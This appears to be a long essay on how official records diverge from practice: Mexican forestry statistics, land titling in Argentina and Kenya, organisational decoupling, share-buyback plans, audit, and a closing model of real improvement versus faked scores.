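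When German foresters recognised the damage, some tried to replace the missing parts one at a time. They put up nesting boxes for birds that had lived in hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after transplanted ant colonies. Scott judges the results mixed, because the foresters were still planting a single species.

### Fire and firewood in Mexico

The anthropologist Andrew Mathews spent eighteen months in 2000 and 2001 studying forestry officials and the people they regulated in Mexico City and the southern state of Oaxaca. Semarnap, the environment ministry at the time, had inherited the long-held official view that country people were destroying forests with fire and axes. In 1997 it required anyone who wanted to burn a field to submit a form ten days ahead stating the place, the time, the area and who would attend.

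In *State Making, Knowledge, and Ignorance* (2008), Mathews reports that he searched the Oaxaca archives for these forms and found no completed ones. Officials had not fined or even cautioned anyone for improper burning in the Sierra Juárez, the mountains north of the state capital, in the previous six years, although farmers across Mexico were burning three to four million hectares a year.

The firewood figures were just as far from practice. People could collect dead wood for their own use without a permit, so most cutting went unrecorded. Local officials added up the few permits and sent the totals to the capital. *Ignorancia, conocimiento y poder* (Mathews 2006) reports that the ministry put national fuelwood production for 1997 at 396,000 cubic metres. The best independent estimate, based on household studies, was 29 to 34 million, roughly 80 times as much. The ministry's total was a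 fair count of the wood cut under permits, but the ministry wrongly presented it as all the firewood cut in the country.

Most of that gap would remain even if these estimates were far off. The figures for illegal commercial logging are less reliable. Mathews compares official production of 7.7 million cubic metres in 1997 with an estimate that industry consumed 20 million in 2000. In Oaxaca, he found that people's guesses about illegal logging depended on their jobs and their politics.

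The firewood statistics were a facade, since they showed almost no cutting while people went on cutting. The rule on burning caused a hidden change, as some farmers burned discreetly or in secret. In parts of the Sierra Juárez people did burn less, but not because of the form. Mathews reports in *Suppressing Fire and Memory* that a paper company that received a logging concession there in 1956 enforced the government's fire restrictions, and that farming was changing at the same time. In the community of Ixtlán, burning stopped as people gave up farming and took up commercial forestry.

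Even real tree planting can serve as a facade. At a forestry convention in Oaxaca in 2000, a senior official recited the number of seedlings planted. Another official complained to Mathews afterwards that the speech had left out how many survived. A forester with thirty years in government went further, saying that no replanted area of a hundred hectares still had living trees five or six years later. That is one embittered man's opinion, but he pointed to a real weakness, since officials can choose to report how many seedlings were planted and leave out how many survived.

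### Why the officials did not find out

A lack of staff explains part of this. The ministry employed 37,000 people, but only 200 or 300 were professional foresters, and Oaxaca alone had more than 7,000 communities. If officials had enforced the burning rule, hundreds of thousands of small farmers would have sent them forms. But Mathews doubts that a bigger staff would have solved the problem. The forest services in India and Pakistan were much larger and better funded, yet they also held on to official doctrine through repeated failures.

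Mexican officials also depended on the people they were supposed to police. German princes owned many of the forests their foresters replanted, but in Mexico communities legally owned about 80% of the forest, and in Oaxaca village brigades did most of the firefighting. The official responsible for the burning rule told Mathews that effective firefighting required good relations with the villages, and he did nothing about the rule beyond sending them a letter.

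Finally, many officials were better off without the information, at least in writing. When the authorities tried to stop illegal charcoal sales in Oaxaca's main market in 1990, riots closed the market for two days. Officials knew they could lose their jobs for enforcing the firewood rules. Jobs were already insecure, because a new president replaced most of the senior staff every six years. A former head of the environmental enforcement agency told Mathews that each level of the bureaucracy rewrote reports from the level below and might remove bad news. Some officials also overlooked violations out of sympathy. One let a truck of illegal charcoal through because it was also carrying a sick child.

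In conversation, the same people were frank. When Mathews asked the official who had presented tiny firewood figures at the convention, he agreed at once that the true amount was many times larger. The minister, Julia Carabias, said she learned a great deal from the petitions people handed her on her travels, although she had to read them warily because some were attempts to harm a rival. The petitions gave her a rough independent check, since her own staff had not written them.

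A record can do harm even when everyone inside the organisation knows it is wrong. Budgets were based on the official records, so there was almost no money or staff for managing firewood. Over time the officials' pretended ignorance became partly real, and foresters knew little about how cutting affected oak, the tree people preferred to burn.

Mathews developed the argument in a book, *Instituting Nature* (2011). Campbell (2013), in *Review of Instituting Nature*, summarizes it as saying that collusion between experts and the public is crucial to making state authority work. If this is right, the facade was more than an administrative failure, because it let the forest service and the villages cooperate on shared goals such as fighting fires.

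They also cooperated on logging. Ixtlán sent the ministry logging reports as detailed as the forms for burning, and Mathews judged the logging reports accurate. The community owned its forest, employed its own foresters and paid full-time clerks to handle the transport documents. It was powerful enough to put pressure on officials, and it profited from legal timber, which it could not move without the paperwork. Less organised communities found legal logging complicated and expensive, and were more likely to cut without permission.

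## Land registers and legal title

Foresters had to fell and replant trees before a forest matched their tables, but a change to a land register can take effect directly. In many countries, the law makes whoever is registered as the owner of a piece of land its legal owner, so a clerk who lawfully changes the entry also changes who owns the land, even if the land itself stays the same.

### From overlapping rights to one owner

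Customary rights to land usually overlap. One family may plant maize in a field, neighbours may graze cattle there after the harvest, and a tenant may farm a corner of it with the family's permission. Clan elders may have a say in whether anyone can sell it. The villagers know who holds which rights, but a tax official or a bank would have to interview many of them to find out.

A cadastral survey replaces these arrangements with a map of numbered parcels. Surveyors measure the boundaries, officials or a local committee hear claims and settle disputes, and a clerk records an owner for each parcel in a register. The entry has room for a name, an area and perhaps a mortgage, but seldom for rights such as a neighbour's right to graze cattle, so these tend to be lost at this stage.

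The legal force of an entry in a land register varies. *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2016) describes two systems. In the first, a public office files deeds, which may be redundant or contradict each other, and a buyer pays a professional to work out from them who owns the land. The file is only evidence of ownership. In the second, officials examine the competing claims before they register a transaction, and the person they register becomes the legal owner. The best-known example is the Torrens system, which Robert Torrens introduced in South Australia in 1858. Laws that give registration this force usually make exceptions, chiefly for fraud.

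Under title by registration, altering the record therefore transfers the property, as well as testing whether the record drives the process. But the register controls only legal ownership, and someone other than the owner may be living on the land or farming it. A register that is accurate about ownership can be a poor guide to who occupies the land, unless courts and police make the two match.

Some records have brought real change mainly through daily use, as official surnames did once neighbours and employers used them too. Metric units took hold in a similar way. France introduced them in 1795, but people went on buying cloth and grain in the old units, and the government had to make the new ones compulsory from 1840. Once every shop had metric scales, people bought goods by the kilogram.

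### The squatters of San Francisco Solano

People who hold titles are often richer or better connected than people who don't, so simply comparing their houses shows little about the titles' effects. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, found a neighbourhood where this problem hardly arose.

In 1981 about 1,800 families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. To keep it from becoming a shantytown, they divided it into small, regular plots. They believed the land belonged to the state, but its thirteen tracts had different private owners. In 1984 the provincial congress passed a law to expropriate the land and give the squatters titles. The government offered the owners compensation in 1986. Eight accepted, and the families on their tracts received titles in 1989. The other five went to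 court for more money. One of those cases ended, and the families on that tract received titles in 1998, while the other four cases continued.

In the main block of 1,082 plots, 419 families got early titles and 173 got late ones. The occupants of another 410 plots could not get titles because the owners were still in court. The remaining 80 plots were eligible, but the occupants had moved, died or missed a registration step.

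The squatters could hardly have chosen their plots with titles in mind, since they did not know the private owners existed. Titled and untitled plots were adjacent and nearly the same size, and the original squatters in both groups had about six years of schooling. The economists also had to exclude families who arrived after the owners had made their choices. To identify them, interviewers asked where the original squatter was living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal in 1986, assuming that every Argentine would remember that day.

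| Outcome | Families without titles | Estimated effect of a title |
|---|---|---|
| Walls of good quality | 50% of houses | +20 percentage points |
| Roof of good quality | 32% of houses | +15 percentage points |
| Built area | 67.6 square metres | +8.3 square metres |
| Household size | 6.06 people | −0.95 people |
| Secondary school completed, ages 18 to 20 | 26% | +27 percentage points (early titles only) |
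| Ever received a mortgage | 0% | +4 percentage points (early titles only) |

The housing results are the most reliable. Architects who inspected the houses scored their overall appearance 37% higher where families had titles. Titled families did not own more refrigerators or televisions, which suggests that they improved their houses because the investment was safer or easier to sell, and not just because the title had made them richer. More of the original families had stayed on titled plots (70%, against 62% elsewhere), so the groups may have become less comparable. But families who received titles late had left at about the same rate as untitled families, and they had still improved their houses about as much as families who received titles early.

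Most of the difference in household size came from relatives other than the owner's spouse and children. Families with early titles also had fewer children after 1989. A house that the family securely owns can serve as savings for old age, so parents might rely less on a large family to support them.

The schooling estimate is less certain, because it covers a narrow age band and reaches only the 10% level of statistical significance. On a broader measure, children aged 6 to 20 without titles were on average 1.95 years behind the normal grade for their age, and early titles cut that delay by 0.69 years. Galiani and Schargrodsky think schooling improved because smaller families could spend more on each child. Consistent with this, the late-titled families had not had fewer children and showed no gain in schooling.

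Titles did much less for credit. Only 4% of the early-titled families had ever received a mortgage, and other borrowing and income did not change. The economist Hernando de Soto had argued that titles would let poor people borrow against their homes and start businesses. But Argentine banks mostly wanted borrowers with steady, well-paid formal jobs, and evicting a family that defaulted could cost more than its plot was worth.

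The titles went to families who already lived on the plots. Officials made the register a more accurate record of who lived where by correcting it, without anyone moving, which is an example of exposure. The same entries also gave the families a legal right they had lacked, and the families changed their houses in response.

### Why the new titles went out of date

In late 2010 the two economists asked people on 368 titled plots who owned them and compared the answers with the official records. Ownership had changed on 136 of the plots since the government issued the titles. For 106 of those, the families had not registered the change, so the official owner of 28.8% of all the plots was no longer the real one.

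Galiani and Schargrodsky blame the cost of registration, and they model the owner's choice. Suppose a home with full title provides benefits worth v a year, and registering a transfer costs c once. An owner who hasn't registered enjoys only a fraction p of those benefits, and p falls over time as papers and witnesses disappear. Waiting another year loses the owner (1 − p)v but saves the interest on the fee, rc, where r is the interest rate. The owner should register when the two are equal, or

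p = 1 − c/(v/r).

Here v/r is the value of the home with full title. The average plot in the survey was worth about $11,700, and local lawyers put the cost of processing an inheritance at about $2,300. That makes p about 0.8, so heirs who expect to lose less than a fifth of the benefit of the home are better off waiting. Registering a purchase cost more, about $3,200, while the average household earned $440 a month. A local estate agent estimated that a title added about 20% to a house's price, or roughly $2,300 on an average plot, which is less than the cost of registering the purchase.

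Waiting can go badly. One woman in the neighbourhood, Griselda, lived on a plot still in her dead mother-in-law's name, because her husband could not afford the inheritance proceedings. She separated from him because he was violent, but they could not afford a divorce and could not legally divide the plot or the proceeds of selling it. He moved into a room at the back and still sometimes hit her.

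### Kenya's registers and the dead

Kenya's colonial government began registering individual titles in African farming areas in 1956, during the Mau Mau uprising. Officials blamed customary inheritance for splitting farms into scattered strips, and in many places they combined a family's strips into one holding before registering it. The scheme also let them reward loyalists with larger and better plots. After independence in 1963, the government extended registration to most of the country's more populated areas.

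Coldham (1977), in *Registration of Title to Land in the Former Special Areas of Kenya*, compared the registers with what people were doing in the early 1970s in East Kadianga, a Luo area in the west, and Gathinja, a wealthier Kikuyu area in Muranga district. His interpreters came from these communities and could tell him which registered owners had died, which gave him an independent check on the registers.

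Some entries had been misleading from the start. Officials in Gathinja did not normally register more than two plots to one person, so men with more land put the extra plots in the names of their wives or sons. One man used a friend, who gave the plot back after registration. The register therefore made land consolidation appear to have gone further than it had.

The larger errors came later, when owners sold land or died and the transfers went unregistered. The Kenyan figures for these transfers are minimums, since Coldham may have missed some. The Argentine figures come from the 2010 survey.

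| Place | Sales not registered | Inheritances not registered |
|---|---|---|
| East Kadianga | 13 of 42 | 28 of 29 |
| Gathinja | 2 of 13 | 33 of 42 |
| San Francisco Solano | 20 of 33 | 62 of 72 |

In all three places, people were more likely to register a sale than an inheritance. A buyer may not know the seller's relatives, and has good reason to want a document that proves the purchase if they dispute it. Heirs usually know each other, and their neighbours know who they are. In East Kadianga, the only heir who registered did so because he wanted to sell part of the land.

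Kenyan heirs also had to go through an exhausting procedure. They needed a death certificate, which they could get only in Nairobi, and the bus journey there could be long. The land registrar then applied to a court, which summoned the relatives. A family that wanted to divide the land also needed the consent of a land control board. There were fees at every stage, and the process could take years. Yet the court had almost no disputes to settle. Families contested none of the 88 succession cases that the district magistrate's court covering Gathinja decided in 1973.

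Some sales also went unregistered. One seller in Coldham's study took the buyer's money and disappeared to the nearest town before signing the transfer form. In Gathinja, people who needed cash for school fees or a bus fare sometimes let a lender farm a piece of their land until they repaid the loan. Coldham found five of these "redeemable sales" and suspected there were more. The custom was old and had no clear place in the new law.

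The register became a facade where land was inherited. It still listed one legal owner for each parcel, but many of those owners had died and their families had divided the land among themselves. The register recorded sales more reliably, but a buyer could not tell from an entry whether it was current.

### Has digitisation closed the gap?

Kenya is slowly moving its land records to a digital system called Ardhisasa, Swahili for "land now". Capital FM Kenya's *Committee queries delayed rollout of land record digitisation* (2026) reports that the country's Auditor-General found only two of its 83 land registries, Nairobi and Murang'a, fully digitised. The ministry's top official replied that the system had also reached Mombasa Island and Isiolo. GIM International's *The long road to digitization in Kenya* attributes the delay to putting accuracy before speed. Thiong’o's *MPs decry slow digitisation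 of Lands system, claim cartels behind delay* reports that members of parliament instead accuse powerful people of obstructing the system to protect corruption.

Githaiga reports in *Kajiado's digital land reforms praised for strengthening ownership, curbing corruption* that officials in Kajiado County, south of Nairobi, credit their digital reforms with reducing corruption and ownership disputes over the past decade. This is plausible, because a clerk may find it harder to slip a second title into a searchable database than into a paper file. But the officials are describing their own work, and even if disputes fell, the entries might not match the people on the land.

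Digitisation can't solve the problem Coldham found unless heirs also come forward. Gathinja was in what is now Murang'a County, one of the two places with a fully digital registry, but an entry in a dead man's name is as out of date in a digital register as in a paper one. Half a century after Coldham's fieldwork, Rajul's (2023) thesis on Siaya County in western Kenya, *Assessing the impacts of land succession practices on keeping land information up to date*, was still concerned with land registered to great-grandparents who had died decades earlier.

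Haugerud and Mwangi (2024), in *Time and title deeds in post-reform agrarian Kenya*, write that many owners never collected their deeds from the registry. Some had nowhere safe to keep them, and others feared that a visit would lead to fees and procedures. Compulsory electronic processing can speed up transactions, but it may require expertise that a small farmer has to pay for.

Rwanda is a useful comparison because it built a national digital register within a few years. Haugerud and Mwangi cite a World Bank study of the programme's first five years, which found that 87% of rural land transactions were not registered. Many of the study's participants blamed the fees. Ali, Deininger and Duponchel (2016) report in *Using administrative data to assess the impact and sustainability of Rwanda's land tenure regularization* that registered sales in 2014/15 covered 5.6% of residential land in the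 capital, Kigali, but only 0.1% of farmland elsewhere. These are shares of all land, not of all transfers, so some of the difference must be because land is sold more often in the city.

### What keeps an entry current

Lower costs would help. Coldham proposed taking uncontested inheritances away from the courts and letting a local chief record what the family had agreed. For poor neighbourhoods like San Francisco Solano, Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest a simple file of deeds run by paralegals and law students. It would offer less certainty than a full register of rights, but more families could afford to use it.

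Rwanda appointed local land managers to try to bring the service closer to landholders. *Improving sustainability of land administration through decentralized service provision* (Ali, Deininger and Duponchel 2016) reports on an April 2016 survey of all the managers. The survey suggested that the service was working and that the managers were in close contact with district land offices, although more training and equipment could help. In their study of the national register, Ali and colleagues found that local services and information campaigns reduced unregistered transfers but did not eliminate them. Heirs who see no benefit in registering may not do so even when an office is nearby. People who need the document behave differently, as the loggers of Ixtlán did with their transport papers.

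Holders also gain little from an entry if courts won't uphold it, and Kenya has moved away from treating the entry as the right itself. The political scientist Onoma writes that Kenya's land documents had become much less effective by the late 1990s, although the state had promoted them aggressively for decades. Outdated entries also make fraud easier. In *Judiciary Exposes Network of Fraudulent Land Titles in Rising Scam Cases* (2025), Olage describes people who use forged papers to transfer land soon after its owner dies, before the heirs have completed succession. Kenyan courts have been cancelling such titles.

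Recent rulings hold that a registered title is only as valid as the process that produced it. This protects heirs from forgers, but an honest buyer can no longer rely on the register alone. The Institution of Surveyors of Kenya warns in *Uncertainty In Land Markets Arising from Succession Processes in Kenya* (2026) that a court may revoke an inheritance years after the heirs have sold the land, which puts the buyer's title and any mortgage on it at risk.

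### Who lost rights

Where courts do enforce a register, people can lose rights that it leaves out. Kikuyu custom had allowed people called *ahoi* to farm another family's land with permission. Coldham met two *ahoi* whom registration had left landless. Each was farming half an acre under a redeemable sale. Fathers still gave married sons a piece of the family farm, as custom expected, but a father who didn't register the gift could legally evict his son. Registered owners told Coldham that nobody else had a right to control what they did with their land, although he thought the elders' authority had been fading long before registration.

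It also matters whose names go on the title. In San Francisco Solano, Argentina, the law gave the title to both the head of the household and the spouse, and 95% of titled plots had a woman as owner or co-owner. Haugerud and Mwangi report that fewer than 10% of women in Kenya hold titles, even though the 2010 constitution and later land laws require equal treatment. Titling may still have left some relatives in Argentina worse off. Titled households had fewer relatives living with them, and Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that a title makes it easier for an owner to refuse to house them. The study did not follow the relatives who had to live elsewhere.

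Haugerud and Mwangi have spent decades visiting farm families in Embu County, on the slopes of Mount Kenya. One woman, whom they call Muthoni, left her husband in the 1980s. Her father helped her start a farm on family land and, by her account, promised her the deed to more than ten acres. He died before dividing his property, and a court appointed a male relative to divide it. Muthoni planted coffee, raised her children and waited for the deed. At first she trusted the relative to act "with a good heart". But as land grew scarce and prices rose, younger men in the family pressed for larger shares, and the portion they talked of leaving her seemed to shrink. After more than twenty years she still had no title.

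Kenyan judges can protect some relatives who have a customary claim to land by ruling that the registered owner holds it in trust for them. The Court of Appeal observed in *Roche v Roche & another* (Kenya Law, 2025) that such disputes come before the courts repeatedly. A relative who wins can recover rights that the register left out, but must first find the money and witnesses for a lawsuit.

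## Organisations that comply on paper

Mexico's forestry ministry kept a rule on burning that it did not enforce, and published firewood statistics that its own staff did not believe. Two decades earlier, the American sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) had explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* why an organisation might tolerate such a gap between its official position and what its staff do and believe for years. They developed the idea from research on schools, where official standards seemed to have little to do with what happened in classrooms.

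Meyer and Rowan define an organisation's formal structure as its blueprint, the chart of departments and posts together with the goals and policies that connect them. The usual theory, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, was that organisations have blueprints because these are the best way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who watched organisations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and managers failed to carry out their own decisions. Meyer and Rowan wanted to know why blueprints were spreading if they did so little to coordinate work.

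### Why the gap lasts

The argument starts from an organisation's need for legitimacy. If investors, governments and customers don't regard it as proper and competent, they may withhold their money and blame it when something goes wrong.

Organisations gain legitimacy by adopting structures that society approves of, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or certified staff. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these structures "myths", which may be true but which people accept without checking whether they work in the case at hand. After an accident, a company with no safety department looks negligent even if its record was good. Managers commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads, and if a plan fails, they can point to the forecasts as evidence that they acted prudently.

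The approved structures then get in the way of the work. Some only add costs, as when a bus company has to run required routes with hardly any passengers. Others are too general, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit a particular class. Different outside bodies also require different things, so an organisation can end up with contradictory rules.

Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organisation might respond when the approved structures don't fit its work, and find a problem with each. If it refuses the structures, it loses support and may not be able to prove that it is efficient without them. If it follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from outsiders, it will soon have trouble dealing with the people it depends on. If it openly admits that the structures don't fit, it loses the legitimacy they bring. If it promises reform, it concedes that its present structure is wrong.

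The stable solution is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps its formal structure but lets the work differ from it. Managers delegate to professionals and don't inspect their work too closely. They set vague goals and count activities instead of results. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". Staff solve practical problems among themselves, often against the rules, and value colleagues who are good at this.

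Organisations try to avoid close inspection or turn it into a ritual, because it would expose the gap between what they do on paper and what they do in practice. Outsiders such as trustees, accreditors and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that makes for a more stable relationship than constant checking. Inspecting people also damages morale, because it implies doubting them.

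Meyer and Rowan do not regard any of this as cheating. Committed staff work hard behind the scenes to keep an organisation running, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". So a facade can arise without anyone lying, if outsiders mistake the blueprint for a description of the work.

Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling in schools, research departments and government offices than in factories whose buyers can judge the product. A customer can inspect a car and a court can rule it defective, but it is much harder to show that a school leaver's education was defective. German state forests were like the factories, since anyone could measure the stacked timber. Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory with examples and propose tests of it, but they do not carry out the tests or take a position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly.

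### Share buybacks that companies announced

Testing the theory on many organisations at once is difficult because a researcher has to observe both the policy and the practice. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines share buybacks, where both can be expressed as numbers. In a buyback, a company spends cash to buy its own shares from investors. American shareholders in the 1980s were pressing for more control over managers, whom they suspected of wasting spare cash on perks and needless acquisitions. A buyback plan looked like a promise to give shareholders that cash. The board approved the plan and the company told the press how many shares it meant to buy, but the plan set no dates, so the company could then buy only a few of the shares, or none.

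The study covered 412 large and medium-sized American companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990 they adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. To measure how far companies carried out their plans, Westphal and Zajac followed each plan for five years and divided the shares bought each year by the number available to buy under the plan. The average was 9% a year. A company that bought 9% of the remaining shares every year would have bought about 38% of the total after five years. The average doesn't show how many companies bought nothing.

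A company might have good reasons to stop buying, such as a price war or an unexpected lawsuit. Westphal and Zajac therefore looked for differences between companies that such events wouldn't explain. They expected chief executives to prefer keeping the cash, since running a bigger company brings higher pay and more prestige, and they expected weak boards to let them. Their index of a chief executive's power combined four things:

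- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined the board after the chief executive took over
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

They also recorded which companies shared directors, because a director who had seen one company announce a plan and ignore it might tell another company that it could do the same.

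Companies that adopt plans may differ from those that don't, so the study first estimated which companies would adopt a plan and used that estimate to correct its analysis of the purchases. It also adjusted for cash flow, debt, size, share performance and industry.

Both predictions held, but the effect of shared directors was larger. Where the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower a year, which is small beside an average of 9%. A firm bought about two points less a year if the other companies on whose boards its directors sat had bought none of their promised shares than if those companies had bought them all. That difference grew to about 3.5 points where the firm's chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average. The evidence that companies learned from each other to leave plans unfulfilled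 is therefore stronger than the evidence that powerful executives did so unprompted.

Investors did little to stop them. In most of their models, Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more stock held by pension funds and other large institutions bought back less, although these owners had the most to gain from checking. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), the two researchers also showed that investors' response to buyback plans turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed.

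The same thing had happened with executive pay. Many companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie a chief executive's pay to the company's performance, but 54% of the plans never led to a grant of shares. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that even unused plans could raise a company's share price. Adopting a plan also relieved the pressure for change, which made other reforms less likely, including those that would have given the board more control.

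In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), Westphal and Zajac found that companies that adopted the pay plans early were more likely to use them as intended, while later adopters were more likely to want the approval that came with them. An investor who learned from the first few companies that an incentive plan meant real reform would have been misled by later adopters' plans.

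These figures don't show what managers intended when they announced a plan. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) came closer by drawing on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. For example, a headquarters may announce an environmental policy in good faith while each factory assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

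### Governments that copy the form

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe a similar pattern in poor countries, which they call *isomorphic mimicry*. A harmless snake can protect itself by looking like a venomous one. They argue that governments can likewise protect themselves by adopting the laws and agencies of well-run states without being able to make them work.

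Foreign donors make it attractive to comply only on paper. A government can pass a procurement law within a year and show it to a visiting donor, whereas training thousands of officials to buy things honestly may take decades and is hard for the donor to observe. If donors pay for what they can see, an agency that copies foreign rules and structures will keep its funding, while one that tries an unfamiliar but workable local method may lose it. Pritchett and his colleagues call the result a capability trap, because the apparent progress removes the pressure to learn to do the work. They add that reformers often make things worse by giving a weak agency more duties than it can handle, so that it breaks down and needs another reform.

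Global Integrity, an American organisation that rates countries' laws separately from their enforcement, judged Uganda's anti-corruption laws close to perfect but gave their enforcement a far lower score. In 2012, Uganda's Auditor General reported that officials had diverted millions of dollars of aid meant for the north of the country, which was recovering from a long war. Several European donors suspended payments.

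But a Ugandan state auditor exposed the theft, so at least one of the institutions that donors liked to see was doing its job. A country's enforcement score can hide large differences between its agencies, and an outsider who dismissed the whole system as mimicry would have missed the agency that worked. Pritchett and his colleagues recommend starting from a specific local problem, trying solutions and judging them by whether the problem shrinks. This is a held-out check, provided officials cannot choose the measure after seeing the results.

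### Policies that people carry out to no purpose

In all these cases, people did not carry out some or all of a policy. In their 2012 research review, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call this *policy–practice decoupling*. They distinguish it from *means–ends decoupling*, in which people carry out the policy but it has little connection to its intended goal.

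Suppose the owner of the twelve bicycle workshops orders a twenty-minute safety inspection of every bicycle. The form lists bells, reflectors and twenty other items, and the mechanics check each one honestly. But most of the customers' accidents come from worn brake cables, which aren't on the list, and the number of accidents doesn't change. If each workshop handles ten bicycles a day, the inspections take forty hours of work a day across the business.

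The mechanics changed what they do and the forms describe it correctly, so this isn't a plain facade. If the process is the inspection of bicycles, the owner has reshaped it. But the owner presumably wanted safer bicycles, and the forms will mislead anyone who reads them as a record of safety. The change isn't a success either, and in one respect it is worse than a facade, because mechanics who only ticked the boxes would have had forty more hours a day for repairs.

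It is also harder to detect. An inspector who compares the forms with the mechanics' work will find that they match. To detect the problem, the owner has to count accidents or test brakes, and in many organisations nobody knows how to measure the equivalent. Stricter enforcement may backfire. If the owner fires mechanics who skip an item, the rest will spend less time on the cables they know are dangerous.

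Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is becoming more common. Outsiders increasingly demand transparency, and in more areas, from the natural environment to staff morale. This makes it harder for an organisation to adopt a policy and ignore it, so it hires people to carry the policy out, whether or not anyone knows that it works. The organisation becomes more complicated, diverts resources from its main tasks and is always reforming itself. On this view, pressure that closes the gap between policy and practice may open another between practice and purpose.

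The distinction is hard to apply because someone has to decide what a practice's purpose is. Meyer and Rowan had argued that even the technical qualities of an organisation's output are socially defined. A company's anti-discrimination training might not change whom managers promote but still protect the company in court. Whether that counts as means–ends decoupling depends on whether an employee or the company's lawyer is judging the training.

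### When audit takes over the work

Audit is the usual remedy for organisations that comply only on paper. The accounting professor Michael Power examined how it works in *The Audit Society* (1997), after British governments had extended auditing from company accounts to universities, medicine and much of the public sector. Auditors seldom have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they mostly examine the organisation's own controls, such as whether it has a complaints procedure and whether staff have documented that they followed it. An organisation therefore has to set up these procedures and records before anyone can audit it.

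Power thought auditing could fail in two opposite ways. Sometimes the audit stays decoupled from the work. A few specialists prepare the documents and deal with the auditors, and everyone else carries on as before, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. In other cases, which he called *colonisation*, the demands of the audit change what people do and value. When the British government began to grade university departments on their research, academics had a reason to focus on publications that would count and to neglect other scholarly work, such as editing and reviewing.

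Colonisation reshapes the work being audited and, like planting pure spruce, can do harm that an accurate record doesn't show. Targets for hospitals and schools have had similar effects, alongside some outright faking. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to keep inspection from affecting their work, but Power's account gives reason to doubt that they always can. His book interprets many examples but doesn't measure how often audits colonise work.

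### How a facade hardens into practice

Rules that an organisation adopts only for show can later come to govern its work. *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), by the sociologist András Tilcsik, traces such a change at a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted formal rules for allocating its budget by objective criteria. The rules were at first a facade, because senior officials who had made their careers under communism went on dividing the money by informal judgement.

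Producing documents convincing enough to keep up the facade took skill, so the agency's older officials hired younger people trained in the new methods. Many of these recruits believed in the rules. As they became more numerous and the older officials lost influence to them, the agency began to allocate money by the rules it had previously only pretended to follow.

In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the change came from a manager rather than new recruits. The sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years in an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability had been official policy there for some time, but earlier principals had left teachers to run their own classrooms. A new principal took the policy literally and monitored what teachers did. *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), which summarises this line of research, calls the outcome "recoupling", meaning that staff tie their everyday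 work to the policy again.

The teachers called it "turmoil". The principal's supervision upset the routines they had built up over the years and their sense of what good teaching was. Many fought her. This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan had warned would happen if managers forced the work to match the blueprint.

Other principals have done the opposite. In *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, Duncan and Everitt studied schools where the state required formal evaluations of teachers. Principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" for the evaluation, and sometimes helped them do it. Teachers followed the district's teaching policies during the evaluated lesson but taught differently on other days. Volkswagen's engineers had similarly programmed their cars to behave differently in laboratory tests, but the principals were trying to spare teachers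 stress.

In both the agency and Hallett's school, long-standing outside pressure had produced only compliance on paper. The rules took hold when people who worked inside the organisation every day, and had some power over the work, either believed in them or insisted on them. Duncan and Everitt's principals had similar authority but used it to protect the teachers' usual methods. This comparison covers only a few organisations, and Tilcsik and Hallett both studied places where compliance on paper had become real, so their studies can't show how often that happens.

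A rule can fail to achieve its purpose even when people follow it. The agency's criteria could have sent money to the wrong projects, and the principal's supervision could have left pupils learning no more than before. The only way to find out would be to check the projects and the pupils using measures that were not part of the rules.

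## When faking is cheaper than improving

Many people in these organisations could choose between following a policy and only appearing to follow it. Sociologists explain the choice mainly by legitimacy and belief. Economists compare the money and effort each option takes, which leaves out a lot but gives a definite prediction about how much of an improved score is real.

### A small model

Suppose the owner of the bicycle workshops gives each mechanic a score and pays 1 for every point. A mechanic can earn points by improving the work (r) or by faking (h). Faking here means any *bypass*, a way to improve the record without changing the process, such as ticking a box for a brake nobody checked. The owner sees only the total,

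score = r + h.

Each extra point costs more effort than the last. Mechanics check the easiest brakes first, and a fiftieth false tick is more likely to attract notice than the first. Let improving cost r²/2 and faking cost c·h²/2, where a higher c means that faking is harder. The mechanic then maximises

r + h − r²/2 − c·h²/2.

At the margin, real improvement r earns the mechanic 1 per unit and costs r per unit, so the mechanic stops improving at r = 1. Faking h also earns 1 per unit but costs c·h per unit, so the mechanic stops faking at h = 1/c. The real share of the gain is therefore r/(r + h) = c/(1 + c).

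| Cost of faking (c) | Real improvement | Faking | Score | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% |

The mechanics do the same amount of real work in every row. An owner who ranked workshops by score would put the one where faking is easiest at the top.

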